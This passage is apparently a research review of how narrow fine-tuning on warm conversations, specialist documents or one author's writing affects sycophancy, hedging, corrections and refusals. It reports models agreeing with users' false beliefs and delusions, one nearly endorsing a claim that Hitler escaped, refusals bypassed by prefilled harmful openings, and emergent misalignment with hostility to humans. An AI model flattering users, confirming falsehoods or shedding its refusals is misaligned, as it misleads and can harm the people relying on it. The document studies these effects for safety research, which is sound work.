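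| Model | Source of warmth | No stated belief | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning | 10.8 | 17.2 |
| Qwen-32B | System prompt | 3.2 | 9.5 |
| Llama-70B | Fine-tuning | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| Llama-70B | System prompt | −2.3 | 0.3 |

In Qwen, a user's false belief added just over 6 points to the gap whether the warmth came from training or from the prompt. In Llama, it added 1.3 points after training and 2.7 with the prompt. Fine-tuning was worse than prompting mainly because it also raised errors when the user had stated no belief. In these two models, the damage specific to fine-tuning therefore looks more like a general loss of accuracy in conversation than like agreement with users.

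A model can be prompted to be warm and still correct people. Shi and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the Oxford warmth prompt, and its TruthfulQA score fell from 74% to 58%. With a different prompt, which allowed brief sympathy but told the model never to agree with incorrect claims just to be supportive, the score rose to 80%. Its replies were rated less empathetic than with the Oxford prompt, but more empathetic than with no instruction to be warm.

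*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested current models in conversations where a simulated user pressed them over five messages. A prompt that put accuracy first cut the share of Gemini 3.8 Flash's conversations that were sycophantic from 64% to 7%, but raised the share in which it failed to respond properly to the user's feelings from 5.5% to 42%. A prompt written to protect both accuracy and responsiveness to feelings reduced sycophancy to 25% with almost no such failures. The researchers tuned that prompt against their own scoring rules, so the result shows that the combination is possible but doesn't show that it is easy to achieve elsewhere.

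### A replication with delusional users

An informal replication posted on a web forum asked whether warm training also makes a model go along with delusions. It used GPT-4o and 2,500 opening questions from ShareGPT, with fresh replies from GPT-4o and 250 refusals of harmful requests to protect the model's guardrails. One model trained on these replies as they stood, which supplies the control that the Oxford study lacked. Others trained on altered versions of them:

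- warm, with a friendlier tone
- cold, with a more serious one
- emoji, with emojis added and the words unchanged
- compliment, with praise for the user placed in front of an unchanged reply, unless the subject was too serious

Another version used the emoji data with system prompts asking for professionalism, which was meant to strengthen what the model learned from the emojis.

In the main test, another chat model played a user who grew more erratic over ten steps, following one of nine scripts. A language model judged how well each trained model pushed back, how far it went along with the user's delusions, and how often it recommended therapy. The warm model did noticeably worse than the control, and the cold model did better. The compliment and emoji models did slightly worse than the control, but the emoji model's difference was well within the margin of error.

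This is useful support for the Oxford result because the warm model did worse than a control trained on the same questions with ordinary replies. Running each conversation 15 times made the averages steadier, but the evidence is still thin because there were only nine scripts.

A system prompt asking GPT-4o for compliments or emojis, with no fine-tuning, had a much stronger effect than fine-tuning on them. This is probably because the training data left the rest of each reply unchanged, so the model learned to praise the user and then answer as if it hadn't. A prompted model writes the rest of the reply after the compliment, so the praise can affect its advice. This suggests that fine-tuning on replies written to flatter throughout would change the model more than fine-tuning on finished replies with flattery added.

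The replication was less successful on the Oxford study's own test. When the user stated a false belief, answers got worse on about as many questions as they got better. Comparing the same question with and without the belief cancels out the model's ordinary mistakes on average, as Ibrahim and colleagues argue. But their models generated replies with some randomness, so individual answers can change in either direction by chance. The replication was done without the original code or data, so its own set-up may also explain the failure.

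### When judges mistake tone for content

The forum experiment's main result may partly reflect tone, because a judge may rate friendly replies as confirming a delusion even when the advice is the same. The scores looked reasonable overall when checked against the transcripts, but the models were more alike than the scores suggested. For instance, neither model questioned the beliefs of a user who described moon rituals. The warm model called the rituals healing and transformative, and the control called them powerful for many people.

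*FIGS* shows that a measure of flattery can fail to separate sound replies from flattering ones. Pulipaka and colleagues had a model write two replies to each of 50 requests for advice. Both replies had the same warm opening and the same reasoning, but one reached the conclusion the evidence supported and the other endorsed the user. ELEPHANT's validation measure flagged 100% of the sound replies and 96% of the flattering ones. Its framing measure did better, flagging 10% of the sound replies and 88% of the flattering ones. The researchers' own judge, which scores the substance of a reply separately from its response to the user's feelings, distinguished the two in 48 of the 50 pairs.

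Graders of factual answers make similar mistakes. In the same study, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.8 Flash graded identical replies to users who disputed an answer. GPT-4o flagged 93 of 400 replies as sycophantic, and Gemini flagged 40. Pulipaka and colleagues read 20 replies that Gemini had flagged but their own judge had cleared. In 11 of them, the model had kept its correct answer. Seven of those 11 opened with a small concession, such as telling the user they were partly right, before rebutting the claim.

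That concern also applies to the Oxford study, which used GPT-4o as its grader too. The grading instructions offer some protection, because GPT-4o was supposed to mark a reply correct if any part of it matched the correct answer. For example, a warm reply from Qwen-32B to a question about where Yves Saint Laurent was born opens with "Oh, I get it now" and then correctly says Algeria. It should pass under those rules, whatever its tone.

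Two of the researchers also graded 235 replies by hand, and GPT-4o agreed with them 90% and 86% of the time. The disagreements are common enough to matter if they fall mostly on warm replies, but the preprint reports agreement only for warm and original replies together. Friendly wording can't easily explain why the gap on plain questions ranged from almost nothing in Llama-8B to 15 points in Mistral-Small, since both models had learned to sound warm.

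A simple remedy is to ask the judge separately whether a factual claim has changed and whether only the tone has. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) does this for 480 statistical analyses written by language models, with the judge comparing each analysis to a correct interpretation.

### Lost corrections or new agreement?

A learned position is the least likely of the three earlier explanations here. The training conversations covered many subjects and had no common thesis, so they were unlikely to teach the models a particular view of Hitler's death or Denver's airport.

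Some evidence suggests that warmth training makes models more likely to agree with users. The gap between warm and original models grew when users stated false beliefs, and grew further when they also expressed emotion. But Ibrahim and colleagues never had users state a true belief. A model that agrees with whatever users say should become more accurate when they are right, an improvement that a general loss of reliability would not produce. Without that comparison, the extra 3.4 points could come from a greater readiness to agree or from weaker answers that any suggestion would change.

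Missing disagreement is harder to detect in these results because the grader had only two labels. A reply counted as incorrect if it matched the false answer or contradicted the true one, and as correct if any part of it was right. Asked whether Denver's airport hides a secret headquarters with underground bunkers, warm Llama-8B called the idea speculative, noted that there was no official confirmation, and encouraged the user to keep exploring. This reply neither endorsed nor rejected the theory, so the E/N/C scheme would label it neutral where a correction was due, but the Oxford grader could only label it correct or incorrect.

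Other replies went further. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want to hear* compares two answers to a question about whether Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model replied that he killed himself in his Berlin bunker on 30 April 1945. The warm model dropped this correction and came close to endorsing the claim, replying that many people believe he escaped and that declassified American documents support the idea.

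The forum experiment fits the question better because it measured pushback and going along with delusions separately. The clearest sign that the warm model pushed back less is that it recommended therapy less often, which a judge is unlikely to confuse with a change in tone. The transcripts also show less pushback and more agreement with delusions occurring together. In one, a user saw signs pointing towards a particular person. The control model half accepted this but advised staying open to other outcomes. The warm model left out that advice and told the user to trust their intuition, adding that they seemed very much in tune with their feelings.

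## Do hedges, caveats and counterarguments survive training on one field's or one person's writing?

Fine-tuning a chat model on one profession's documents or one person's writing can remove its hedges almost completely or add new ones, depending on how the training replies are worded. Whether caveats and counterarguments survive is much less certain, because the evidence consists mostly of comparisons between related models and a few single cases.

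### Premise corrections are scarce before any fine-tuning

In an example from Zhu, Chen and colleagues' *Cancer-Myth* (2025), a user writes that their 70-year-old mother has advanced lymphoma and that her companions say she will get no treatment at that stage, then asks what to expect. The chat model describes palliative and hospice care but doesn't mention that lymphoma is treatable even at an advanced stage, and sometimes curable. Each piece of advice may be sound, but the reply leaves uncorrected a false belief that could lead the mother to miss treatment.

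Zhu and colleagues collected 994 myths about cancer and had chat models write patient questions that assumed the myths were true. They kept only questions that a model had answered without correcting the myth, and 585 remained after physicians checked them. Gemini 1.5 Pro fully corrected the false assumption in 27.2% of these questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 19.8%, GPT-4-Turbo in 15.4% and GPT-4o in 5.8%. This selection makes the rates lower than we should expect in ordinary use. It disadvantaged GPT-4o most, because GPT-4o had already failed just over half of the candidate questions.

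Lack of medical knowledge doesn't seem to be the main cause. Three cancer physicians rated GPT-4-Turbo's answers to real patients' questions 4.13 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.20 for answers by licensed social workers.

In a later version of the study, Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, and none corrected more than 43% of the false assumptions. An optimised prompt raised the rate to 80%. But with that prompt, models also reported false assumptions in 41% of the questions that physicians had confirmed had none.

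These low starting rates make losses hard to detect. If a hospital fine-tuned GPT-4o and then found that it corrected the false assumptions in 4% of these questions, the drop from 5.8% would show very little about the effect of the training. A useful test would need false assumptions that the original model reliably corrects.

### Legal and medical models

Few studies compare a medical, legal or financial model with the model it was fine-tuned from on any of these behaviours. Researchers have some reason to study general-purpose models instead. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), which has nine models diagnose a simulated patient, focuses on general-purpose models because patients increasingly use them for medical information.

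The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from law. *The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain* (El Hamdani, Bonald and colleagues, 2024) tested several small models on 8,920 factual questions, such as who wrote the majority opinion in a named case. One was SaulLM, a version of Mistral-7B trained further on legal documents. The researchers tested each model with and without an instruction to say "I don't know" when it could not answer, and with and without five worked examples. The table shows percentages, and an answer counts as correct if it contains the right name.

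| Model | Examples | Told it may abstain | Abstained | Correct, of questions answered | Correct, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaulLM | None | No | 0.1 | 60.9 | 60.9 |
| SaulLM | None | Yes | 85.6 | 68.3 | 9.9 |
| SaulLM | Five | No | 0.0 | 62.9 | 62.9 |
| SaulLM | Five | Yes | 39.8 | 81.2 | 48.9 |
| Mistral | None | No | 1.4 | 58.5 | 57.7 |
| Mistral | None | Yes | 14.9 | 65.3 | 55.6 |
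| Mistral | Five | No | 0.8 | 60.0 | 59.5 |
| Mistral | Five | Yes | 5.8 | 63.0 | 59.4 |

Legal training didn't stop SaulLM from abstaining. When the prompt allowed abstention and gave no examples, SaulLM abstained almost six times as often as Mistral. But its correct answers fell from 60.9% of all questions to 9.9%, so about 60% of the questions it declined were ones it could have answered correctly, which is close to what random abstention would produce. With five examples it was more selective, and about two-thirds of the questions it declined were ones it would otherwise have got wrong.

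The comparison can't show that legal text caused the difference, because El Hamdani and colleagues tested the chat versions of both models, which had separate assistant training. SaulLM's readiness to say "I don't know" may come from that training instead of from legal text. SaulLM also isn't a narrow fine-tune in the usual sense, since its legal training did not start from a finished chat model.

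SaulLM hardly ever abstained unless told it could. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, found something similar in general models answering medical exam questions. They had GPT-4.1-mini delete details essential to the answer, and separately added an option to abstain. Adding the option generally made models more uncertain than deleting the details did. Larger models and instruction-tuned models were not consistently better at abstaining. A fine-tuned model that never says "I don't know" may therefore behave exactly as the original model does under the same prompt.

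The medical evidence has a similar weakness. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Health-related Queries with Presuppositions* (Kaur, Choudhury and Pruthi, 2023) tested chat models including BiMediX, which was trained on clinical data. The prompts raised health claims at five levels of insistence, from a neutral question to a demand for an article presenting the claim as fact. Averaged over all levels, BiMediX rejected 56% of false claims, compared with 52% for GPT-4 and 47% for ChatGPT. When the user demanded an article, BiMediX supported 39% of false claims, compared with 60% for GPT-4 and 62% for ChatGPT.

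A model can evidently still correct users after medical training, but Kaur and colleagues did not test the model BiMediX was made from. That model might have corrected users more or less often.

The general models sometimes added a caveat to a reply that supported a false claim. Among such replies to neutral questions, 25% of ChatGPT's, 28% of GPT-4's and 32% of Bing Copilot's advised the user to consult a medical professional. InstructGPT, an older model with less alignment training, rarely gave this advice. A reply can therefore contain a caveat even if it has lost its correction or never had one, and counting disclaimers would make such a reply look cautious.

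Stock refusals were just as misleading. About 9% of ChatGPT's replies started with a phrase such as "As an AI language model, I cannot provide", but 84% of those still discussed the claim. If a fine-tune removed only the opening phrase, a phrase count would show a large loss of abstention even though users received much the same information.

### Training can add hedges or remove them

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, used SFT to make three open chat models hedge more accurately. Their aim was for a model to sound only as sure as it is. They measured how sure a model is of a claim by sampling many answers to the same question and finding the share that do not contradict the claim, called *C*. They rated how certain the wording sounds on the same scale, from 0 to 1, and called this *D*. The faithfulness of a reply is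 then

1 − the average of |*D* − *C*| over its claims.

If a model says flatly that Elmo pushed Big Bird, but half of its other answers name someone else, *D* is 1, *C* is 0.5 and the reply scores 0.5. Saying it was "possibly" Elmo would score close to 1. The overall score averages replies within bands of confidence and then across the bands, so easy questions don't dominate. A model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence scores 0.5.

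To make the training data, the researchers drew ten answers from each model to each of 5,654 trivia questions and estimated *C* for every answer. Another model then added a matching phrase to each answer, such as "possible" for values between 0.4 and 0.55 and "very likely" for those between 0.8 and 0.9. Training on these rewritten answers raised faithfulness from 0.52–0.53 to 0.71–0.79. Asking the original models to express uncertainty raised it only to 0.55–0.59, because they added hedges that had little to do with their confidence.

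In the largest model, the improvement carried over to two other sets of questions, and accuracy fell by no more than 3.6 percentage points. Fine-tuning therefore does not always weaken a model's expressions of doubt. But this method only teaches a model to qualify its own answers and does not teach it to doubt the user's. When asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, one trained model gave the odd reply that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley did.

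*LoRA on Your Own Q&A*, a post on the ai-field-notes blog, describes a single case in which fine-tuning eliminated hedging in the replies tested. The blogger had Llama 3.1 8B write questions and short answers from 11 of their technical articles, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on 231 of the pairs. On 44 other questions about the articles, the share of replies that hedged or declined to answer fell from 61% to zero.

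The original model was right to hedge, since the articles were private and it had never seen them. After training, the number of correct answers rose from four to eight, but the number with the key fact wrong also rose, from 20 to 22. The fine-tuned model had learned what an answer in this project looks like without reliably learning the facts. Asked for the port number of a database, which was 5432, it replied "8000", a number that several of the articles mention in another context.

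Two features of the experiment probably contributed to the total loss. The author had discarded any training pair whose answer contained a refusal phrase, so the data included no examples of admitting ignorance. The average reply also shrank from 70 tokens to nine, which is too short for most caveats, though long enough for "I don't know". All the test questions were about the same articles, so the result doesn't show whether the model also stopped hedging about anything else.

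Specialist documents and private notes are full of facts that are new to a model, and training on them may encourage false confidence. In *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on long human-written answers from seven fields, including biomedicine and finance. When the model then wrote short biographies, 50% of its factual claims were true. Removing the claims least familiar to the model from the training answers raised this to 71%. The same change produced a gain of only 5 points in a larger Qwen model.

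Some of the gain may come from the model saying less. The researchers replaced an answer with an apology when every claim in it was unfamiliar, and the Llama model's biographies became less informative. They also propose keeping the full answer and adding a list of the claims the model is unsure about. This would at least give the model examples of doubt when a company needs its specialist facts in the training data.

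### Models trained on one author

*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) describes a model fine-tuned on the works of Daniel Dennett. The researchers asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, collected four answers to each from the model, and had readers try to pick out Dennett's. According to *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023), 25 experts on Dennett's work chose correctly 51% of the time, where guessing would give 20%, and people with no background in philosophy did little better than chance.

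This is strong evidence that fine-tuning can reproduce an author's manner, but it provides little evidence about pushback. The Dennett model was fine-tuned from GPT-3, a base model that had little assistant pushback to lose. Any objections in its answers must come from Dennett's prose or from pretraining, whereas a fine-tuned modern chat model might also have kept a habit of objecting from its assistant training.

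A model trained on one author's prose can evidently still express uncertainty. *How far can we get in creating a digital replica* (Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel, 2022) reports a pilot for the project and prints four replies from a Dennett model to a question about whether Dennett would accept that AI could have phenomenal consciousness. Two replies leaned towards yes and two towards no, and three included "I don't know" or "I'm not sure".

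The split is also a reason not to assume that such a model has learned its author's views. Dennett regarded "phenomenal consciousness" as a misleading concept, and Strasser and colleagues thought none of the replies showed a real grasp of his position. They printed the four replies to illustrate how much the output varied, so the even split may not be typical. But a writer who asked this model once and got the answer they hoped for could easily mistake it for a position the model had learned.

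### Fine-tuning and prompting on the same author

Fine-tuning reproduces an author's literary style much better than prompting does. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, readers with postgraduate training in creative writing compared short imitations of an author by AI models and by human writers. They strongly preferred the human versions when the models had only seen examples in a prompt. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on the author's complete works, they judged its version closer to the author's style about 74% of the time. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-written, compared with 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

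Fine-tuning removed many of the stock habits of chat-model prose, such as clichés. It may also have removed habitual hedges and caveats, but we can't tell from the study, because a model writing a passage of fiction has no occasion to disagree with anyone.

Fine-tuning also used 583 times as many tokens as prompting on average, according to *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*. But a longer prompt might not have closed the gap in results. In *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026), models received up to 20 excerpts from an author and imitated that author best with five.

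One practitioner found the reverse for an author's judgement. In *The Model Learned My Voice, Not My Judgment*, an adviser on AI infrastructure describes fine-tuning a model on 563 examples drawn from their own work. The tuned model picked up their rhythm, vocabulary and way of framing an argument, but it recommended suppliers in ways they never would. When the adviser compared replies to advisory questions with their own published answers, the untuned model beat two fine-tuned versions 12 to 1 and 13 to 0. Adding a single paragraph of the adviser's positions to the system prompt worked better than either round of training on every group of tests.

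The scores are so lopsided that chance is unlikely to explain them, but general damage from fine-tuning plausibly could. One fine-tuned version invented performance results and another repeated itself on open-ended questions, and a model in that state would lose whatever it had learned about suppliers. The paragraph also had an advantage because it stated the adviser's views explicitly, whereas the fine-tuned models had to infer them from the training examples. In the Dennett pilot, by contrast, the fine-tuned models gave better answers than an untuned one, perhaps because a small GPT-3 model was so poor at philosophical questions that almost any relevant training would help.

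The adviser's tests measured how closely a model matched the adviser, not how often it challenged them. A model prompted to follow a list of someone's positions may well agree with that person more, just as a prompt can make a model warmer. The case is still relevant to the writer who found a fine-tuned model more attuned to their thinking, because hearing an idea developed in one's own voice could feel like being understood, even if the model has learned none of the views behind that voice.

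### Text without a second speaker

Training data made from one person's writing, like the journal and book examples described earlier, rarely include a reply that challenges the user, because the author has no second speaker to disagree with. In the Dennett data, the user's part was blank.

Essays contain objections, but the author chooses and usually answers them. Dennett, for example, quotes opponents at length, and Strasser and colleagues worried that their model would attribute those opponents' views to him. Training on such text gives a model many examples of defending the author's ideas against opponents, but very few of telling the person it is talking to that their idea is wrong.

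One hypothesis is that a model trained on one person's essays will raise fewer objections to new ideas, because it treats the user's message as the start of a passage to continue. It would still object, perhaps more than before, when a user defends a view that the essays attack. Caveats would also become rarer, unless the author often writes them.

The studies of single authors measured style and resemblance, not whether hedges, caveats and counterarguments survive. Two practitioners' accounts are consistent with a loss of pushback, although neither concerns personal writing. In *Fine-Tuning Gemma 4 E2B*, a programmer describes training a small chat model on about 5,000 pairs of sound instructions and correct code. Given a specification that contradicted itself, the fine-tuned model wrote 60 lines of confident but wrong code, while the original model pushed back. The programmer blames the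 lack of training examples in which the right reply was to question the instruction. That is a reasonable guess, but it is based on one prompt, and the programmer didn't test a model trained on mixed examples.

The other account, *i trained a domain expert llm*, describes a security-rule checker that passed everything it was shown. Its developer wrote 67 examples in which the correct verdict was negative or the evidence was insufficient. After two rounds of training on them, the model's score on cases that deserved a "Deficient" verdict rose from 8% to 67%. In the infrastructure adviser's case, 40 examples of declining were enough to teach a model to stop inventing benchmark results. Small numbers of examples can evidently teach a particular kind of resistance, but judging a security setting is very different from objecting to someone's theory.

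If the hypothesis is right, it matters whose writing is used for the assistant's messages. Suppose the writer has corresponded with a critic about why towns decline. Training a model to produce the writer's letters would teach it to defend the writer's theory against objections, while training it to produce the critic's letters, with the writer's as the user's messages, would teach it to object to the writer.

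## Why would narrow training remove disagreement?

Researchers have proposed several reasons why narrow fine-tuning can weaken pushback even when nothing in the training text penalises it. Most were first offered to explain why fine-tuned models refuse fewer requests, and they lead to different predictions about whether a model will also stop correcting people, start agreeing with them, or adopt new views.

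### Reversion to the base model

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that a chat model tends to slip back towards its base model when it is trained further. They call this tendency elasticity and explain it through data compression. A model that predicts a text well can also store it in few bits, because the ideal code for a token of probability *p* is −log₂ *p* bits long. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of one eighth takes three. Training on several bodies of text therefore resembles searching for one code that suits them all, and the largest body influences the result most.

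In their simplified model, the probability of a continuation is an average over the datasets, weighted by size:

*p* = Σ *p*ᵢ|*D*ᵢ| / Σ |*D*ᵢ|.

A chat model is pretrained on a large body of text, then trained on a much smaller set of assistant data. When it is fine-tuned on a new dataset that is smaller still, it compresses both older datasets less well as the new one grows. Its compression of the assistant data worsens faster, by a factor roughly equal to the ratio of pretraining text to assistant data. If there is 1,000 times as much pretraining text as assistant data, the assistant's habits deteriorate about 1,000 times as fast as what the model learned in pretraining.

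This derivation treats the model as if it had trained on all three datasets together. In real fine-tuning, the older data are absent and affect the outcome only through the weights already learned from them, so the result is closer to an analogy than a proof.

The experiments give the idea some support. Ji and colleagues saved three versions of a model during SFT and trained each on replies written by the others. Training a later version on an earlier one's replies gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though the closest losses were 0.1719 and 0.1721. In another test, they trained models on safe replies and then on unsafe ones. The models with the most safe training lost their safety fastest at first, and the decline then levelled off. But a model that becomes unsafe after training on unsafe replies may be learning from them rather than reverting. Neutral text, such as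 a writer's essays, would better test whether models revert.

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models on harmless examples from the Dolly dataset. They first measured how strongly each example would change a chat model's weights (its gradient norm), then trained models on the 3,000 examples with the highest norms, 3,000 near the median, or 3,000 chosen at random. The table shows the percentage of attacks that drew harmful answers, and how much each model's predictions differed from those of the base model and the original chat model (KL divergence, where 0 means identical predictions).

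| Model | Training examples | Harmful answers | Distance from base | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 2.1 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | High gradient | 18.4 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 12.7 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Moderate gradient | 5.8 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 3.2 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | High gradient | 15.1 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 9.8 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
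| Llama-3.1-8B | Moderate gradient | 4.9 | 0.68 | 0.06 |

The examples that did the most damage also left the models closest to their base versions, as elasticity predicts. But the most damaged Llama model was still much closer to the original chat model than to the base model. The high-gradient examples were mostly short-answer tasks, where the target was a few words and the chat model would have written a paragraph. Some of the apparent reversion may therefore be a change of format. Bach and colleagues found only a modest tendency for these examples to push the weights towards their pretrained values, and only in the final layer.

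Their results also extend a little beyond refusals. Three models scored 4 to 8 points higher on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, when trained on the examples with the lowest gradients than when trained on examples with moderate gradients, but they scored up to 1.9 points lower on the tasks being taught.

Reversion to base-model behavior explains lost refusals well but lost corrections poorly, because base models accept a user's framing about as readily as most chat models do. It also predicts that a fine-tuned model will hold to its answer better than before when a user asks only "Are you sure?"

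If narrow training moves a chat model back toward its base model, it should make more errors when the user names a wrong answer, because base models are less likely to stick to the right one. A forced-choice test would count those errors as added agreement, even though the model's tendency to please users had not increased. For refusals, this explanation predicts an absence of disagreement.

### Loss without reversion

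A model can lose a behaviour without returning to anything. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, explain how training on harmless maths could damage refusals that it seems to have nothing to do with. For a small change Δθ in the weights, they approximate the damage to a skill as

½ Δθᵀ**F**Δθ,

where **F**, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the skill is to movement in each direction. Only a few directions are very sensitive. A random step among billions of dimensions would almost certainly miss them, which makes harmless fine-tuning look safe.

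Springer and colleagues argue that training misses them only at the start. If *g* is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, then after a short training time *t* the weights have moved by approximately

−*tg* + (*t*²/2)(∇*g*)*g*.

The first term may avoid the sensitive directions entirely. The second comes from the curvature of the loss and can bend the path into them. Movement in those directions then grows with *t*², and damage grows with the square of that movement, so damage grows with *t*⁴. Doubling a very short training run would multiply the damage by 16.

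The proof of this growth assumes, among other conditions, that the starting model already performs the skill perfectly. The main experiments tested other parts of the theory. In two small chat models, the overlap between the weight changes and the sensitive directions separated most of the damaging datasets from the harmless ones after full fine-tuning. With low-rank adapters, which many private users rely on, the overlap did not clearly distinguish them. The steep growth also can't continue for long, since in the 2023 experiments with Alpaca and Dolly, extra passes through the data did not necessarily weaken refusals further.

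This account predicts that the model loses whatever skills the training disrupts, which could include correcting people. It doesn't explain why the model would endorse users more, but it would fit the finding that the warm models made more mistakes on plain questions, where the user had stated no opinion to agree with.

Disagreement might also fade simply because the training replies contain none. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar in which every symbol could expand in, for example, six ways. They then fine-tuned the models on text that used only three of the six. The share of expansions using the other three soon fell from half to nearly zero, although nothing in the training explicitly penalised them.

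The models could still interpret the missing rules in a prompt, and they lost this ability only after training for orders of magnitude longer. The time until a model stopped using a rule was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time until it forgot the rule was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. At a tenth of the learning rate, a model would therefore take 10 times longer to stop using a rule and 100 times longer to forget it. A model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one showed a similar gap.

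By analogy, a model trained on the writer's essays might soon stop raising objections while still recognising a bad argument. Guo and colleagues describe something like this for refusals, where the damage was mainly in the late layers that turn recognition of harm into a refusal. The analogy with the grammar is imperfect, because Luo and colleagues' training text constantly showed the model a permitted rule where a missing one could have gone. Essays may never present a situation in which a good assistant would object, so they give the model less evidence against objecting.

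### Shallow training

Refusals may be easy to remove because they depend on the first few words of a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96% of its replies to a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". It also reports that chat models' token predictions on harmful answers differed most from their base models' predictions at the beginning of the answer.

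The probability of a harmful reply *h* to a request *x* is a product:

π(*h* | *x*) = π(*h*₁ | *x*) × π(*h*₂, *h*₃, … | *x*, *h*₁).

The probability of a harmful answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so training can make it tiny by reducing only the probability of the first token. If the model gets past that token, the rest of the answer remains nearly as likely as before. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama chat model went on to give harmful content 42% of the time, and this rose to 57% when they supplied 40 tokens.

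Narrow fine-tuning could remove refusals in the same way. Training on summaries or code teaches the model new ways to begin a reply, the refusal phrase becomes less likely, and the rest of the reply follows from the new opening. To test this, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on harmless data while penalizing changes to their predictions, with a much stronger penalty for the first five tokens of each reply. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat answered harmfully, which was 1.5% before fine-tuning.

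| Training data | Ordinary fine-tuning | First tokens protected |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4 | 3.2 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 |
| School maths | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The protected model learned the first two tasks almost as well as the unprotected one, and maths slightly less well. This is good evidence that the opening matters, at least in Llama. We can learn little from a Gemma model, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same data left nearly all of its refusals intact.

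A model with shallow refusals can still recognize harm deep into a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signal of harm becomes clearer further into a harmful reply, although it shows up mainly when researchers insert the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. Training can also make refusals less shallow. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged version of DPO suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did.

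The account best explains the loss of other kinds of pushback when the objection opens the reply. A model that would have begun "Actually, Einstein was good at maths" loses the correction if it learns to begin with the requested letter instead. Changes to the opening less easily explain the loss of caveats, which often come at the end of a reply, or of objections that may appear only after several helpful paragraphs. Where the account does apply, it predicts that replies will omit disagreement, but not necessarily that they will endorse the user's view.

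### Shared internal directions

Training may also move the model along an internal direction that affects several traits. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews research on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. Earlier research identified such directions for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and found that they shift together during fine-tuning. The paper also explains that changing a model's weights can act like steering, because a low-rank adapter can learn to add a fixed vector to the activations at every token. If that vector points in the sycophancy direction, the fine-tuned model behaves as if someone were steering it towards sycophancy in every conversation.

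Some behavioural evidence also suggests that narrow training changes several behaviours together. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares how several undesirable behaviours change after 13 narrow fine-tunes. A single component accounts for 77.5% of the variation in the pooled results. But the correlation for sycophancy ranges from 0.95 after training on faulty maths to 0.21 after training on incorrect material about education, so the behaviours don't change in a fixed proportion. These fine-tunes also used wrong or harmful replies, and training on harmless essays might not affect the same component. But training on warm conversations, which are harmless, made most of Cheung and Yang's models more compliant, as we would expect if the directions for warmth and compliance were linked.

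The main objection comes from Vennemeyer and colleagues, who could steer sycophantic agreement, well-founded agreement and praise separately. They could still do so after removing any overlap between the directions, and the separation also appeared in free-form conversations over several turns.

That result weakens the idea of a single agreeableness setting, but it doesn't rule out traits changing together. Researchers can choose to steer a model along one direction, whereas fine-tuning shifts whichever directions help it reproduce the training replies. If those replies are warm, flattering and agreeable, training can strengthen all three traits because they appear together in the data, rather than because they are linked inside the model.

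Either way, the account predicts added agreement if training moves the model towards agreeing.

### Erosion or a new persona

Emergent misalignment occurs when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 replies containing insecure code. The model then expressed hostility to humans and recommended violence. Models trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code requested for teaching purposes, did not show these behaviours.

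In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) interprets this as the erosion of earlier training. Giordani compared three versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model: the base model, the chat model, and the chat model after fine-tuning on insecure code. The chat model assigned a low probability to a reply that wished for the power to kill dangerous humans, while the other two assigned it similar, much higher probabilities.

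Giordani then computed an "alignment direction" at each layer by subtracting the base model's average activations on insecure code from the chat model's. Along this direction, the fine-tuned model stayed close to the chat model in the early layers and moved gradually towards the base model in deeper layers.

This is less conclusive than it looks, because measuring along a single line between the base and chat models can show how far the fine-tuned model has moved back toward the base model, but not whether it has also changed in other ways. Giordani acknowledges that part of the analysis, a comparison of training signals, does not prove erosion.

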